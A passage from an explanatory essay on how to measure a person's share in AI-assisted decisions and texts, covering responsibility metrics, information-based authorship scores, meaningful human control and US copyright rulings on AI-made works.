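| Student's own accuracy | Aid's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
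| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theory's predictions were close in two of the four conditions but badly wrong when less accurate students had the accurate aid. These students should have followed the aid nearly always, but they relied too much on their own judgement, and much of their extra share consisted of mistakes. They performed worse with the aid than the aid did alone, so they would have scored better by copying the colour of the square.

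A second experiment, with 30 students, found nearly the same gap between the theoretical human share (12 percent) and the measured share (43 percent). The researchers also tested an aid that flagged almost every defective item but raised many false alarms, a trade-off that didn't match the students' incentives. With this aid, the theoretical share was 73 percent and the measured share was 85 percent. The students relied less on the mismatched aid, as the model predicts.

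Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the theoretical and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. But the correlation compares only six averages, and a theory can rank situations correctly while being far off about the size of the human share.

Felt contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with measured contribution, but it depended most on how good the students thought the aid was. Douer and Meyer call felt contribution "subjective responsibility", although they measured it with three questions about how much the student had used and needed the aid. They asked separately whether a human with such an aid "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, average answers to this question ranged from 4.3 to 5.9, higher than the ratings of contribution. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, but the students may have thought that someone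 can contribute little and still be responsible.

These are early results with very simple automation. The aid gave one of two signals, the students learned immediately whether they were right, and most of them studied engineering. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to an operator in an industrial control room, which is more realistic but still very different from working with an AI system that scores applications and drafts the reasons for rejecting them.

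### Random reversals

Suppose the grants officer doesn't read any files. She reverses six of the AI's recommendations at random, three of the 50 to fund and three of the 50 to reject. The table of her decisions is the same as before, and ResQu uses only that table, so her share is still 0.33.

This result comes from the assumption that there is no internal noise, which means all unexplained variation is attributed to the person, whether it comes from judgment, carelessness or random choice. The theoretical version of the measure avoids the problem by assuming a rational person. But an auditor would have to use the measured version, which doesn't distinguish independent judgment from random choice.

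One possible fix is to subtract the uncertainty that would remain for someone who also knew everything in the application. If the officer judges applications consistently, their contents explain her six reversals, so there is nothing to subtract and her share stays at 0.33. If she decides at random, the contents explain nothing and her share falls to 0. An auditor could estimate the difference by giving her the same application twice, some weeks apart, without telling her, and checking whether she treats it the same way.

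Even with the repair, an officer who reads every file and agrees with every recommendation has a share of 0, the same as someone who signs without reading. ResQu therefore faces the same objection as a count of changed decisions.

It also gives her no credit for the two criteria she wrote, which shaped every recommendation, because the model counts the recommendations as the automation's. If she had written all five criteria and the AI had only applied them, she would still get 0 for agreeing with the results. Justin Fox would also get 0 if the final list of NEH grants had followed ChatGPT's answers exactly, even though he chose the question.

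Another difficulty is deciding which of the AI's variables to include. The figure of 0.33 uses only its recommendations, but the full formula also covers its 500 scores. If no two applications have the same five scores, the scores identify each application, and in a record of 100 decisions they leave no uncertainty about the decision on it. Her share then drops to 0 without any change in what she did. An auditor would need a much longer record to find out whether the scores predict her decisions or just happen to be unique.

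### Measures for a single past decision

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the ResQu formula for repeated decisions and adds two measures for a single event.

One of them concerns the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely something is: the estimate from the system's information alone (S), the estimate from the person's own information alone (H), and the estimate from both together (B). The person's share is:

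distance from B to S ÷ (distance from B to S + distance from B to H)

Distance here means the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and 1 for two that have no possible outcome in common. If the person's information adds nothing, B equals S and the share is 0.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a system flags an item as a "signal", the kind of item the person is supposed to accept. Based on the flag alone, the chance that the item is a signal is 72 percent. Based on the person's own observation alone, it is only 1 percent. Combining the two gives 8 percent. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 for the flag's estimate and 0.16 for the person's, so the person's share is 0.58 ÷ 0.74, or about 79 percent, even though the system is generally more accurate than the person.

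The other measure concerns how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected value of what the person did with that of the best available option:

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) ÷ e^(value of the best action)

Suppose the person rejects the item and it turns out to be a signal. With the payoffs in the example, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting −8.4. Rejecting was the best option, so its reasonableness is 1 despite the bad outcome. Accepting would have scored almost 0.

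Reasonableness is about the quality of a decision, and a foolish decision can still be a person's own. The formula also has the technical weakness of depending on the units. If we divide all the payoffs by ten, as if counting in tens of dollars, the reasonableness of accepting rises from almost 0 to 0.20, although the choice is the same.

The information measure is more useful for authorship because it can count agreement as a contribution. Suppose the AI's recommendation makes it 85 percent likely that an application deserves funding, and the officer's own reading, taken alone, makes it 75 percent likely. If the two are independent and the chance was initially even, together they make it about 94 percent likely. Her share is about 0.36, although she changed nothing. If she hadn't opened the file, she would have had no information of her own and her share would be 0.

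But this figure assumes that she combined the evidence as she should have. It would still be 0.36 if she read the file and then deferred to the AI. Someone would also have to find out what her reading suggested before she saw the recommendation. Offices rarely record this, but they could ask officers to write down a provisional view first.

### The human share of a text

Grants offices also send letters, and an AI may write them from a few words of instruction. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure for this sort of work. ResQu starts with the automation's part and looks at how much uncertainty is left. Xie and colleagues start with the person's part and look at how much uncertainty it removes:

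human contribution = mutual information between input and text ÷ self-information of the text = 1 − I(text | input) ÷ I(text)

The *self-information* of a text, I(text), measures in bits how unlikely its exact words are according to a language model. I(text | input) is the same measure when the model is also given what the person typed. If a letter has 200 bits of self-information without the person's instructions and 50 bits with them, the person's contribution is 1 − 50 ÷ 200, or 0.75.

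When someone asks a chatbot to polish a finished poem, the result is easy to predict from the input, which already contains most of the words. The poem is harder to predict from a summary, and harder still from a title alone. Xie and colleagues found that scores for human contribution fell in this order. When annotators compared pairs of texts, the scores matched their judgments 95.93 percent of the time.

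Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found the same order in 30 news articles, using the small language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the person supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| A full draft to polish | 0.85 |
| A summary | 0.71 |
| A title | 0.54 |
| Only the subject | 0.49 |

They then showed that the measure is easy to inflate. They added eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a request that otherwise supplied only a title, and told the model to work them into the article. A model can hardly predict a random code it hasn't seen but can easily predict one it has, so the measure gives the human a lot of credit for each code. Although the codes added nothing to the story, the average score over 300 articles rose from 0.55 to 0.75, higher than the score for supplying a summary.

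The score also depends on which input the evaluator sees. Amin and colleagues scored the same articles, written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, twice. The human contribution averaged 0.85 when they used the full prompt, including the codes, but 0.15 when the codes were missing from the prompt. A company with complete logs and a teacher with only part of the conversation could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text.

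Xie and colleagues later added an estimate of the *minimal* human contribution for when the prompt is unavailable. It is higher for texts that a model is unlikely to write unprompted. Adding the random codes to the finished articles inflated it too, from 0.36 to 0.68.

The measure weights each part of a text by how surprising it is, not by how much it matters. Amin and colleagues estimate that fluent AI-written prose carries roughly 1.4 bits per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a 200-word letter contains nearly 400 bits, of which the decision to fund or reject the applicant accounts for at most 1. An officer who made that decision and left the wording to the AI might therefore be credited with about a quarter of one percent of the letter, while one who supplied a long reference number would be credited with more.

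Xie and colleagues warn that contributing information isn't the same as being creative or being an author. But a different formula wouldn't solve every problem, because a prompt can itself come from an AI system. Suppose the human contribution to a conversation is 0.8 if the officer wrote the prompt and 0 if she pasted it from another chatbot. Any method that uses only the conversation must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.4 in one of them. Amin and colleagues recommend keeping evidence of how people produced a text, such as revision histories and authenticated logs.

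### Whether the numbers suggest a minimum

These formulas do not set a point between 0 and 1 where authorship might begin. Even a conventional cut-off would be hard to set for texts, because scores vary with the model. For the same 300 news items, supplying a title scored an average of 0.55 with Llama and about 0.72 with DeepSeek, so a minimum of 0.6 would count title-writers as authors with DeepSeek but not with Llama.

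A ResQu value of 0 is special because the automation's variables then fully determine the outcome. Douer and Meyer hold that meaningful human control requires *some* causal responsibility, which sets the minimum just above 0. But a careful officer who agreed with every recommendation would not meet this minimum, while a careless officer who clicked the wrong button once would.

A higher minimum would have a worse side effect. As AI systems improve, a rational officer should overrule them less often, so her share falls even if she works just as hard. If the law required a share of 20 percent, officers with a very accurate AI could meet it only by rejecting good advice. The students with the accurate aid rejected good advice even without such a rule, and their larger share came with more mistakes.

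## Control over the features that matter

An information measure gives no more weight to the bit recording whether an applicant gets a grant than to any other bit in the letter. Another approach is to identify which properties, or *features*, of the decision a person determined through her choices and reasons. These features include who gets the money, on what grounds and on what conditions.

Suppose an officer gives the AI a one-sentence instruction to fund only projects that will be free to the public, and the AI writes 100 letters of 200 words each. Her sentence determines which kinds of project can get money. A colleague might rewrite half of every letter without changing any result or reason. On this approach, the officer contributed far more to the decisions than the colleague.

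### Control, influence and luck

Someone influences a decision if it would have been different without her. To control it, she must also be able to change it in the way she intends. Suppose the officer adds "rural communities" to a criterion because she wants to help remote villages. The AI starts favouring applicants with rural addresses, including a city theatre whose accountant works from a farm. Twelve recommendations change, so she has influenced them, but she hasn't controlled them, because hardly any of the changes help a village.

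Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, similarly holds that people control their state only if their influence on it is effective and pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. The influence must also be "unconditioned", meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on someone else's willingness to accept it. Michael McDonald's influence over the NEH grants failed this test, since his advice could save a grant only if the DOGE staff chose to take it.

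A result can also match a person's wishes without her having controlled it. *Power and luck* (2012) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose an officer wants a museum to get a grant. The museum has an 85 percent chance if she does nothing and 95 percent if she argues for it. Her luck is 0.85 and her decisiveness only 0.10, so if the museum gets the grant, that will mostly be luck.

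Decisiveness is a kind of counterfactual dependence, so it has the same problem in the case of an officer who studies a file and agrees with the AI. Some philosophers avoid this problem by asking how a person reached her decision instead of how much she changed the odds of the outcome.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful control, because a person's whole task may be to push a button when a light comes on. Even a large causal contribution isn't enough if the person doesn't know what the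 system can do.

They start from *guidance control*, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain moral responsibility. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it is her own and responds to reasons. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help but can't make himself go outside. He lacks guidance control because his phobia doesn't respond to the reason for helping. The test depends on how the actual process works, and doesn't require that the person could have brought about a different result. An officer who funds an application on its merits can therefore pass, even if her director would have overruled a rejection.

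Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people and machines working together. They propose two necessary conditions:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person who helps design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame or praise her for those effects.

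A system can give the right answers and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that could tell wolves from huskies only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking requires that the answers would still be right if the facts were different. An AI that scored public benefit by the length of an application would fail too, even if this year's longest applications happened to be the best.

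Tracing can fail even when people collectively know everything they need to. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. A grants office would have the same problem if only the software supplier knew that the AI misreads budgets and only the officer realised that applicants would hold her responsible.

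These conditions are too broad for authorship because they concern whether *anyone* has control. The reasons that a system tracks may belong to its designers or to lawmakers instead of the person operating it. An AI that applied a ministry's funding policy might meet both conditions even if the officer only signed the decision. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, give the example of an assistant that won't offer its user certain plane tickets because other people's preferences outweigh hers. The assistant might be under meaningful control without being under the user's control. To tell whether the officer is an author, we have to ask whether the decision followed *her* reasons.

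### Degrees of control

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, describes several ways in which control comes in degrees. It can be more or less direct, since a driver turns the wheel herself while a passenger gives instructions to a chauffeur. It can be more or less robust, since a skilled driver keeps control of a car in bad weather and a poor one may not. It also has at least five dimensions:

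1. whether the thing follows the person's values, wishes or instructions
2. how well she understands it
3. whether she can monitor it
4. how easily and precisely she can intervene
5. whether she can change or stop it

One person may have a lot of control on some of these dimensions and little on others. The grants officer can stop any grant by refusing to sign, but she may not know why an application scored 3 instead of 4. Control can also be spread across several people. For example, the officer may be able to stop the system, while only an engineer can change it.

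Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also set minimums for conditions that come in degrees. Tracking requires *sufficient* responsiveness to reasons, and they accept that people may have to set "a reasonable threshold" for how reliable a system must be. The threshold depends on the setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. Tracing is a yes-or-no condition that requires at least one person to have the necessary understanding. But understanding comes in degrees, and Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the framework deliberately leaves open how much is enough. Knowing how a system usually behaves might be enough, or someone might need expert knowledge of its workings.

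Meaningful human control is therefore an all-or-nothing status with a graded basis, like Rawls's range property.

### Reasons that change during the work

Someone writing with a chatbot may not know what she wants to say until she has rejected several drafts. In *What Makes Creation Human?* (September 2026), Yuxi Cao argues that the usual idea of tracking doesn't fit this kind of work because it treats a person's reasons as complete before she starts.

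Cao also thinks that a system can meet the tracking condition too easily. If a user asks for a picture of a cat in boots and gets one, the system seems to have followed her request perfectly, even though she chose only the cat and the boots and the system's defaults may have determined the style and most of the rest of the picture. The United States Copyright Office makes a related point about control in considering whether prompts make someone an author.

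Cao's alternative, *dynamic-reflexive tracking*, has four conditions:

1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
2. She considers these changes and accepts or rejects them, instead of drifting towards whatever the system produces.
3. The changes affect how the work develops.
4. She can reject an output in a way that alters what comes next, and can take the work in a direction that the system didn't offer.

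The person doesn't have to put her reasons into words. A feeling that "something is wrong here" can count if it consistently guides what she rejects and revises. Cao also keeps a minimal tracing condition, which requires an identifiable person to understand the AI's part in the work and be able to answer for the key choices.

These conditions apply to decisions too. Suppose one of the officer's criteria requires a detailed budget, and she sees from the AI's first results that this shuts out small charities that can't afford an accountant. She decides this is unfair and rewrites the criterion, and the AI's next recommendations change accordingly. Although her criterion has changed, she has more control over the decisions than if she had never looked at the results.

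Part of Cao's criticism seems overstated, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already say that a system must adjust when a person's reasons change. But their tracking condition sets no requirement for how those reasons change. A user who sees a polished picture may persuade herself that it is what she wanted all along. Cao's third condition, an important addition, excludes reasons that people make up afterwards, because those reasons had no effect on the work.

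Cao doesn't offer a scale for measuring control or claim that the four conditions are enough for authorship. The paper includes questions that creators can ask themselves, such as what kind of impressive output they would still reject. But their answers may reflect how well they can explain their choices rather than whether they controlled them. Cao suggests that researchers compare what creators report with their revision histories and the outputs they rejected.

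### Listing and weighting features

An auditor who wants to compare officers needs something closer to a measurement. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. List the features of the decisions that someone could have settled differently.
2. Change the person's input, such as a criterion or an instruction, and keep everything else the same.
3. See which features change and whether they change in the way she intended. Score each feature from 0, if it doesn't follow her at all, to 1, if it follows her completely.
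4. Give each feature a weight for its importance, with the weights adding up to 100. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose the grants officer's two criteria are public benefit and originality, and the AI's three are budget, track record and timetable. When the auditor rewrites one of the officer's criteria, the AI judges the applications by the new version, so the officer scores 1 for each of her two criteria. She scores 0 for the AI's criteria and for its scoring of the applications. Her final check changed six outcomes out of 100, so she scores 0.06 for that feature if we count only the changes on record.

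The weights could reflect the programme's purpose. If it exists to fund original projects that benefit the public, the officer's criteria matter most. The weights could also reflect what determined who got the money. If nearly all the applicants did well on public benefit and originality, the AI's criteria and scoring made most of the difference.

| Feature | Officer's control | Weight by purpose | Weight by effect on results |
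|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit criterion | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Originality criterion | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Budget criterion | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Track record criterion | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Timetable criterion | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Scoring the applications | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Final check | 0.06 | 10 | 10 |
| **Officer's total** | | **55.6** | **10.6** |

If the minimum for authorship is 25 out of 100, the officer is an author when we weight by purpose but not when we weight by effect. Both weightings are defensible. A minister who wants to know whose idea of a good project the programme follows has reason to weight by purpose. An applicant rejected for a weak track record has reason to weight by effect, since the officer's criteria had little to do with the rejection.

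The example also shows a problem with adding up the scores. Suppose the officer read all 100 files and would have overruled the AI whenever she disagreed. Her score for the final check should be 1, which raises her totals to 65 and 20. She is still below the minimum when we weight by effect, even though every outcome had to pass her judgment. Adding the scores treats the final check as one feature among seven, although it can override the other six. An auditor should therefore assess the final check separately, or give it much more weight when the officer really uses it.

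### Three objections

One objection is that anyone who already thinks the officer is the author can choose weights that make her one. An office could prevent this by fixing the weights before anyone knows who settled which feature, just as it should fix its criteria before it sees the applications. But that wouldn't show that the weights were correct.

There may be no correct weights. Kozlovski makes a similar point about AI systems that score every reason for an action. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer has to balance justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Scoring each of these would "manufacture a unit of measurement" that may not exist.

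Kozlovski also points out that people can compare things without a unit. Justice has no unit, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas. Some comparisons of control are equally clear, such as comparing an officer who checks every file with one who writes the same criteria but checks nothing. The procedure can support those comparisons even if its percentages mean little.

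Another objection is that people can divide features in many ways, which changes the officer's percentage even though her work is the same. She wrote two of the five criteria, or 40 percent. If we combine the AI's three into a single criterion called "feasibility", she wrote two of three, or 67 percent. If we instead split the AI's budget criterion into staff, travel and equipment, she wrote two of seven, or 29 percent.

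Weights can solve part of this problem. If the budget criterion has a weight of 10, its three parts can share that 10, so splitting it doesn't change her total. Someone still has to choose the main features, and a reasonable starting point is whatever the office must justify to applicants, such as its judgment of their budgets. This list will vary between offices, but it is less arbitrary than one an auditor makes up, because people already rely on it when they challenge a decision.

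The third objection concerns a system that predicts the person's reasons. Suppose an AI has learned from ten years of an officer's decisions and can predict what she would decide, and why, 97 times out of 100. The office uses it while she is on leave. The decisions made during her leave nearly always match her reasons, but she doesn't seem to have made them.

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao distinguishes predicting what someone used to prefer from responding to the reasons she has now. A system may have learned that an artist used to like blue without registering her reason to use it in this picture. We can test the difference by changing the officer's reasons. Suppose she visits a failed project while she is away and concludes that the office should stop funding pilot schemes. If the AI keeps funding them because she always did, its earlier decisions matched her reasons without being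 controlled by them.

A system that kept learning about her would be harder to dismiss. Kuilman and colleagues discuss assistants that act on a person's current preferences and others that act on what the person would want with more time and knowledge. The second kind might make better choices, but she would find those choices harder to understand. She might also accept a mistake because she assumed the assistant knew better.

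Suppose the AI reads the officer's messages every day and correctly infers that she has turned against pilot schemes. Its decisions then follow her current reasons. If she set it up for this purpose, checks what it does and can stop it, she has indirect control, like a passenger with a good chauffeur. If the office built it without telling her, she supplies the reasons but has no say in how the AI uses them, and Cao's second and fourth conditions fail.

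A person's choice is also harder to predict when her reasons don't favour one option. Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be better than the other, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in such cases people can create a new reason for one option by committing themselves to it. Two grant applications may be like this. If an AI scores them 71.2 and 70.9, it is easy to miss that someone still had to choose between them. An officer who makes that choice herself adds something that the AI couldn't have found in her earlier reasons.

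### Does control give a better minimum?

A decision's central feature is its result, such as whether an applicant gets the money. We could define the minimum human contribution by control over that result instead of by a percentage. A person would then be an author of the decision only if the result followed from her reasons, either because she judged the case or because she set the standard used to decide it.

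This minimum gives more plausible answers than causal share or counterfactual dependence in several cases:

| Person | Share or dependence | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who judges a file carefully and agrees with the AI | She changed nothing | Yes |
| Officer who rejects an applicant by clicking the wrong button | She changed the result | No |
| Officer who signs a grant without reading the file | Her signature was necessary | No, unless she set the standard |
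| Technician who restarts the server | His work was necessary for every decision that day | No |
| Officer whose director would have overruled a rejection | The applicant would have got the money anyway | Yes |

It also explains why these cases differ, which a cut-off such as 20 percent can't do. The technician and the careless officer affected the results, but the results didn't follow from their judgment of the applications.

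Setting a standard is harder to assess. If an officer writes all five criteria clearly and the AI applies them as she intended, the results follow her reasons even if she never sees a file. Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT was much vaguer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept that others will hold him accountable for the result. That seems right about accountability, but the person controls only the choice to toss the coin, not how it lands. Fox likewise controlled the choice to ask about DEI, but had much less control over which grants ChatGPT would count as related to it.

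The minimum also doesn't specify how responsive to reasons a person has to be. Suppose an officer skims each file and would overrule the AI only if she noticed something outrageous, such as an application in the name of someone who died years ago. She responds to only a few of the relevant reasons. She has more control than an officer who never opens the files and less than one who studies them. An office could reasonably require more before calling the decisions hers, but it would have to choose how much more.

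## The United States copyright test for works made with AI

United States copyright law already sets a minimum based on control. Someone who makes a picture, a text or a piece of music with an AI system can get copyright only in what they contributed to its form, and nobody owns the rest. The rule applies to wording and images, so in a grants office it would cover a rejection letter but not the decision to reject the application.

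### Original expression

Copyright protects *expression*, the particular form someone gives to an idea, such as the words of a novel or the lines of a drawing. It doesn't protect ideas or facts. Anyone may paint an elephant at sunset, but copying another artist's painting of one can infringe her copyright.

The expression must also be *original*, meaning that the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde by the photographer Napoleon Sarony. The company argued that photographs have no human author because a machine makes them. The Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and found that Sarony fit the definition because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the facial expression he wanted.

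In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a rival could copy the listings in Rural's telephone directory. Rural had worked hard on them, but copyright doesn't reward effort alone, and putting names in alphabetical order isn't creative. The Court also said that the level of creativity required is "extremely low" and that most works meet it. Even in those works, authors get copyright only in the parts they originated.

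That limit applies to photographers too. *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013) concerned a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. A federal appeals court held that the photographer's copyright didn't cover the pair's pose, their clothes or the church with blue sky behind it.

### A human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, wrote that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Many provisions of the Copyright Act would make no sense if the author were a machine. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70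 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). The ruling therefore stands, but it doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had created the machine. The judges didn't rule on this argument because he had waived it, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reported. So *Thaler* established that a machine can't be an author, but not how much a person has to do to be one.

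The Copyright Office asks applicants which parts of a work a human made, as well as who that person is. The human-authorship requirement therefore has more practical effect than Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the case, predicts. The commentary expects little effect because it argues that applicants need only name whoever created or used the AI system instead of the system itself.

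### Ways of working with AI

The U.S. Copyright Office explained how it decides whether works made with AI can be copyrighted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It wrote the report after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright.

The test is easiest to apply when AI only assists. Film studios use it to make actors look younger or to remove a crowd from a shot, and a writer might use it to suggest an outline for a book she then writes herself. Neither use affects copyright in the film or the book. The Copyright Office considers how people used a system rather than what kind of system it is.

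People can also give an AI system their own work to build on. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face surrounded by roses and had an AI system turn it into *Rose Enigma*, a realistic picture of a cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were still visible in the result. The Office registered the picture, but only for the parts of the drawing that a viewer could still see. Kashtanova had given up any claim to the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows.

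The Office refused to register *Suryast*, which an AI painting app made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph. Both applicants started with original work, but this applicant's photograph wasn't clearly visible in the finished picture.

A third way to contribute is to arrange or edit what the AI produces. Someone who arranges AI-made pictures creatively can hold copyright in the arrangement, but anyone may still copy one of the pictures by itself. The Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements. Edits can also be copyrighted if they are creative enough. Some tools help by letting the user mark one region of a picture and change only that.

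### Why prompts alone aren't enough

Prompts caused the most disagreement. The Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology generally available in January 2025, prompts alone don't give people enough control to make them authors of the output.

Staff at the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with further instructions about fog, focus and lighting. The image included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" they had requested. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, size or pose, so Gemini filled these in. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The Office argues that a prompt like this supplies an idea, while the system determines most of the expression.

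The same prompt can also produce very different pictures, as the staff found when they ran theirs again. This variation shows that the prompt left a lot open, but it is weaker evidence about users' control than it seems, because a user can get consistent pictures without controlling more of what is in them. Midjourney, a popular image generator, produces nearly the same picture each time if the user fixes the *seed*, a number that sets the starting point for the image. Fixing the seed gives the user no more control over the cat's fur than before.

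Another reason comes from cases about people who hire others to make things. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what a piece of software should do and how it should sort data, but wrote no code, and the court held that she wasn't an author of the software. The main exception is for helpers who carry out instructions mechanically. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. The court held that he was the author because the printer hadn't changed the substance of his work. The Office accepts that AI systems might one day give users that much control.

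The comparison with hired artists is imperfect because a client who loses a copyright claim to a painting usually loses it to the painter, while nobody holds the copyright in an AI-made picture if the user's claim fails. The Office therefore can't justify rejecting the user's claim as protecting the real author, and its case depends on the claim that the user supplied only ideas.

In the Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't strengthen a user's claim to copyright. Each revision gives the user more images to choose from, but no more control over how the system makes them. The hours spent revising are irrelevant because, under *Feist*, effort is not a basis for copyright.

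Some commenters on the Office's plans argued that a user becomes the author of an output by accepting it, just as a painter does by keeping an accidental splash. This theory, *authorship by adoption*, goes back to *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the resulting variation and copyright it.

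The Office rejected the theory as a basis for claiming AI outputs. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, had told the Office that someone who looks for a picture of an elephant at sunset in a gallery, and finds one, doesn't become its author. The engraver's case is different because he made the rest of the engraving and the slip came from his own hand. Copyright is stricter than the liability rules in the NEH case, where the government made ChatGPT's answers its own just by adopting them.

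### Three applications

Kashtanova also wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and generated its pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the whole book and then found out about Midjourney. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the pictures and text on each page, but not the pictures themselves.

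*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is a picture of a woman with a face like fractured glass and a slice of melted cheese on her head. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, generated a first image and then used *inpainting*, in which the user marks part of a picture and the system replaces only that part. He did this about 35 times and chose which results to keep. The Copyright Office at first refused to register the picture, but registered it in January 2025 after Keirsey sent a video of his process. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

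Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office without mentioning AI, but the Office learned from the publicity that he had used Midjourney. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief, describes how he made it. By his own account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, he received four images and could choose one to get four variations on it. When he had an image he liked, he retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software. He refused to disclose his prompts, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick.

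The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering his contributions if he excluded the Midjourney image. Allen declined and twice asked the Office to reconsider. It refused both times, and he sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

| Work | What the person did | What the Office did |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Wrote the text, prompted for pictures and laid out the pages | Registered the text and the arrangement |
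| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Generated an image and replaced chosen parts about 35 times | Registered the arrangement of the AI-made parts |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Entered at least 624 prompts, chose an image and retouched it | Refused to register the whole picture and offered to consider the retouching |

The number of prompts doesn't explain these results, because Kashtanova and Allen both entered hundreds and neither got copyright in the resulting images. Keirsey could keep one part of his picture while changing another, so he decided which pieces went where. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. It adds that nothing in the record shows his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one.

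The variations Allen asked for resembled the image he had picked, so his choice at one stage affected what he saw at the next. This makes the difference between his process and Keirsey's a little smaller, but he still couldn't keep one figure and replace the one beside it. He also claimed more than Keirsey's registration covers, since he wanted copyright in the whole picture and not just in an arrangement or a set of edits.

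### The disclaimer rule

Applicants must exclude, or *disclaim*, any material they didn't create if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it. The rule also applies to works made without AI. Someone who publishes an old novel with a new introduction has to disclaim the novel, and a musician has to disclaim samples from other people's recordings. A brief description of the disclaimed material is enough. The Office doesn't ask for a list of tools or for "the precise proportions" of the work that each one created, so it never calculates a human share.

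According to the government's brief, Allen probably could have registered his picture if he had followed this rule. The registration would have covered his edits but not the Midjourney image, whose figures, composition and lighting are almost unchanged in the final picture. He could then have sued someone who copied his edits, but not someone who copied only what Midjourney had produced.

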